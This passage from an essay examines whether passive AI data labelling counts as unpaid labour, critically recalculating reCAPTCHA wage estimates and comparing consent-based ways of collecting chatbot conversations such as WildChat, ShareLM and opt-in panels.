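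People who call passive labelling unpaid work usually cite a large estimate of the hours or wages involved. Searles and colleagues estimate that people spent 819 million hours on reCAPTCHA, worth $6.1 billion in wages. An essay in the Australian literary journal Cordite cites these figures as a measure of unpaid labour, though it concedes that solving CAPTCHAs in bed is not comparable to working in a digital sweatshop.

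Searles and colleagues estimate the hours separately for each version. For the distorted words, they multiply 9.8 seconds by 100 million puzzles a day for five years, which gives 497 million hours. For the later checkbox and picture version, they multiply an average of 3.53 seconds by the same daily number for nine years, which gives 322 million hours. They value each hour at $7.50, which they say is the federal minimum wage. The actual minimum is $7.25, which would make the total $5.9 billion.

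The daily number matters most, because doubling it doubles the total. It comes from a 2010 web page, and Searles and colleagues assume it stayed the same until 2023. They consider this assumption conservative, and it may well be. The 3.53-second figure comes from their study of more than 3,600 people, mostly students at one American university. Paid online workers in the earlier experiment took considerably longer.

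Only part of this time was spent labelling. Searles and colleagues estimate that 20% of the later sessions included a picture puzzle, at 10.4 seconds each. In the rest, people just ticked a box, which labels no picture. In the word version, only one of the two words needed a label. The table shows how the total changes with the same daily number, assuming that both words took equally long to type.

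| Time counted | Hours | Value at $7.50 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 819 million | $6.1 billion |
| Words and picture puzzles | 687 million | $5.2 billion |
| Unknown words and picture puzzles | 439 million | $3.3 billion |
| Picture puzzles only | 190 million | $1.4 billion |

The last row matters because reCAPTCHA's words took no longer than a conventional CAPTCHA in the 2008 test. If websites would have used a conventional one anyway, the labelling took no extra time. The same could be true of the picture puzzles, in which case the extra time would be close to zero. The larger totals measure the time people spent on reCAPTCHA, not the time they would have saved if Google had thrown the answers away.

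Searles and colleagues also value the labels at $8.75 billion to $32.3 billion, by applying Google's prices for labelled data to 250 billion puzzles. But if each reliable label took three people's answers, the range would fall to between $2.9 billion and $10.8 billion. Buyers probably would not have paid full price for so many labels that Google had chosen, either.

Divided among a billion people, 819 million hours comes to about 49 minutes each over 14 years, worth about $6. This makes it hard to argue that any one person was seriously exploited. But Google could gain a great deal from contributions that were trivial for each person, so the question of who should share in that value remains.

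### Paying for data

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, among others, argue that companies should treat data as labour and pay for it. They reason that people's contributions make AI systems valuable, and that payment would share the gains and give people a reason to supply better data.

The standard defence of unpaid labelling is that users get a free service in return, which is how the court saw Gmail in *Rojas-Lozano v. Google*. This doesn't cover paying subscribers, whose chats ChatGPT also uses for training by default. Free users who opt out also keep the service, so providing labels isn't a condition of access. A company could answer that it can afford the free version only because most people leave training on. That may be true, but the company should then tell users, so that they know what they are exchanging.

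Individual payments would be small. At the $0.08 per answer that ECHO paid, someone who compared two chatbot responses once a month would earn 96 cents a year, and processing the payment could cost more than that. Companies could instead offer a discount to everyone who leaves the training setting on, or pay into a common fund.

Payment can also make labels worse by rewarding speed. A person who earns $0.08 per answer makes $9.60 an hour at 30 seconds per answer and $57.60 at five seconds. Payment also attracts people who come only for the money, as happened with ECHO. An unpaid user has no reason to produce extra labels, but also has little reason to label carefully.

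Direct comparisons of paid and unpaid people are hard to interpret. The unpaid users in Searles and colleagues' study, who didn't know about the research, solved picture puzzles with 93% accuracy, compared with 71% to 81% for paid workers in the earlier experiment. But the unpaid users were mostly students who needed a real account, while the workers were creating a pretend one. On the checkbox, the unpaid group's accuracy was 80%, within the workers' range of 71% to 85%. These results show that unpaid people can be accurate, but they don't establish that payment makes people careless.

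A developer can reduce the problem by paying for accuracy, but then somebody has to define accuracy. Olshansky's *An Incentive To Label* proposed rewarding people for building public datasets, and another forum user worried that "high quality" would come to mean whatever suited a company's goals. When the labels record preferences, paying for accuracy would also teach people to hide unusual tastes, as rewarding agreement does.

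### Ways of asking

Researchers have already collected everyday conversations with consent. *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website. Visitors needed no account, but had to agree twice before they could chat. The first screen described what data the researchers would collect, how they might use it and that they might keep it for as long as necessary. Visitors then had to confirm in a second box that their data "may be published or shared".

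This produced just over a million conversations from about 205,000 internet addresses in a little over a year. Consent was clearer than with a training setting that is on by default, because nobody could miss the request. It was also very broad, covering research, product development and sharing with third parties. A visitor who agreed would know that strangers might read the chat, but probably not that a reply such as "shorter, please" would later serve as a label. The researchers removed names and other identifying details and replaced internet addresses with codes, although they acknowledge that others could use the codes to link one person's conversations.

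Much of the research on learning from users' replies relies on WildChat. Its users knew their conversations were being recorded and still corrected the chatbot, rephrased requests and complained. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes the conversations as "unfiltered" and "unsolicited", and nobody told the users what to ask. Announced collection can therefore supply useful labels, though these may differ from the labels people would supply without knowing about the recording.

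The larger problem is who used the service. Zhao and colleagues expect that many users worked in IT, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they would avoid on a site with accounts. *Trust No Bot* (2024) makes a similar point about sensitive or disallowed tasks. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh found in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) that more than a third of the English conversations in the first release involved generating fiction, and that a small number of heavy users dominated it. WildChat users also gave no ratings (*Worth the Wait?*, 2026), so researchers can't check their guesses against what users said they liked. The service was also expensive enough that the researchers suspended the GPT-4 version for several months in 2023.

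Donation gives people more control. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) introduces a browser extension that records conversations on several chatbot sites. A banner shows that it is recording and has a button to pause it. Conversations stay on the user's computer for 24 hours before the extension uploads them, and during that time the user can read, rate or delete them. A program on the server removes names, addresses and phone numbers before publication. Users can still ask for deletion later, but the researchers warn that someone may already have downloaded a copy.

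The delay lets people decide after they know what they wrote, so their consent is more informed than if they had agreed in advance. It also lets them remove embarrassing conversations, which the published data will therefore underrepresent. ShareGPT, an older tool, made users click to share each conversation. An automatic filter flagged 0.16% of its user messages as toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat. Part of the gap must come from the different users, but people also tend not to publish their worst conversations.

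Few people donate their conversations. The ShareLM collection holds more than 2.3 million conversations, but most come from existing datasets such as WildChat, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues say the ShareLM extension's own user base is still small. In their trial, ten people rated the extension highly, and half of them used it to rate or delete conversations, but a trial with ten willing testers can't show how many ordinary users would install it.

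A company could instead recruit an opt-in panel of people who resemble its users and agree to be recorded for months, perhaps for a fee. The company would then have their consent and a way to correct for who takes part. A panel of 2,000 people who each had one conversation a day would produce 14,000 conversations in a week, as many as Kleine Buening and colleagues used for training, though theirs were already filtered for feedback. The panel would not work for very rare signals. If each member received 20 messages a day and left hearts on 0.1% of them, collecting the 100,000 hearts that Meta used would take nearly seven years.

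Telling people about the recording only afterwards keeps their behaviour natural while they are recorded. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* recommends explaining a study afterwards when advance notice might distort it. For training data, the company should ask before it uses the label, because it can't easily remove the label's effect from a trained model. It might store the tenant's copied letter for a day, then ask to train on it, much as BITE asked before sharing browsing history. This works fully only once, because the tenant will know about the recording the next time.

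| Method | Consent | Cost to the developer | Main bias | Natural behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free access for logs | Explicit but broad | Running the chatbot | Who wants free, anonymous access | Mostly, though users know |
| Donated conversations | Explicit, with time to delete | Low, but few donors | What people are willing to publish | Mostly, before deletion |
| Opt-in panel | Explicit and potentially detailed | Recruitment and fees | Who agrees to recording | Probably, if members get used to it |
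| Notice after the fact | Depends on asking before use | Low | Who says yes | Yes, the first time |
| Paid annotators | Explicit, as part of a job | High | Guidelines and other people's requests | No |

The entries on natural behaviour are partly guesses, because none of these projects compared people who knew about the recording with similar people who didn't. A chatbot company could test this by showing a random half of its users a short notice about the recording beside the copy button, then comparing how often each half copies. It would need only the totals for each half, not the text of the letters. If the rates hardly differed, the company would lose its best reason for not telling users about the recording.
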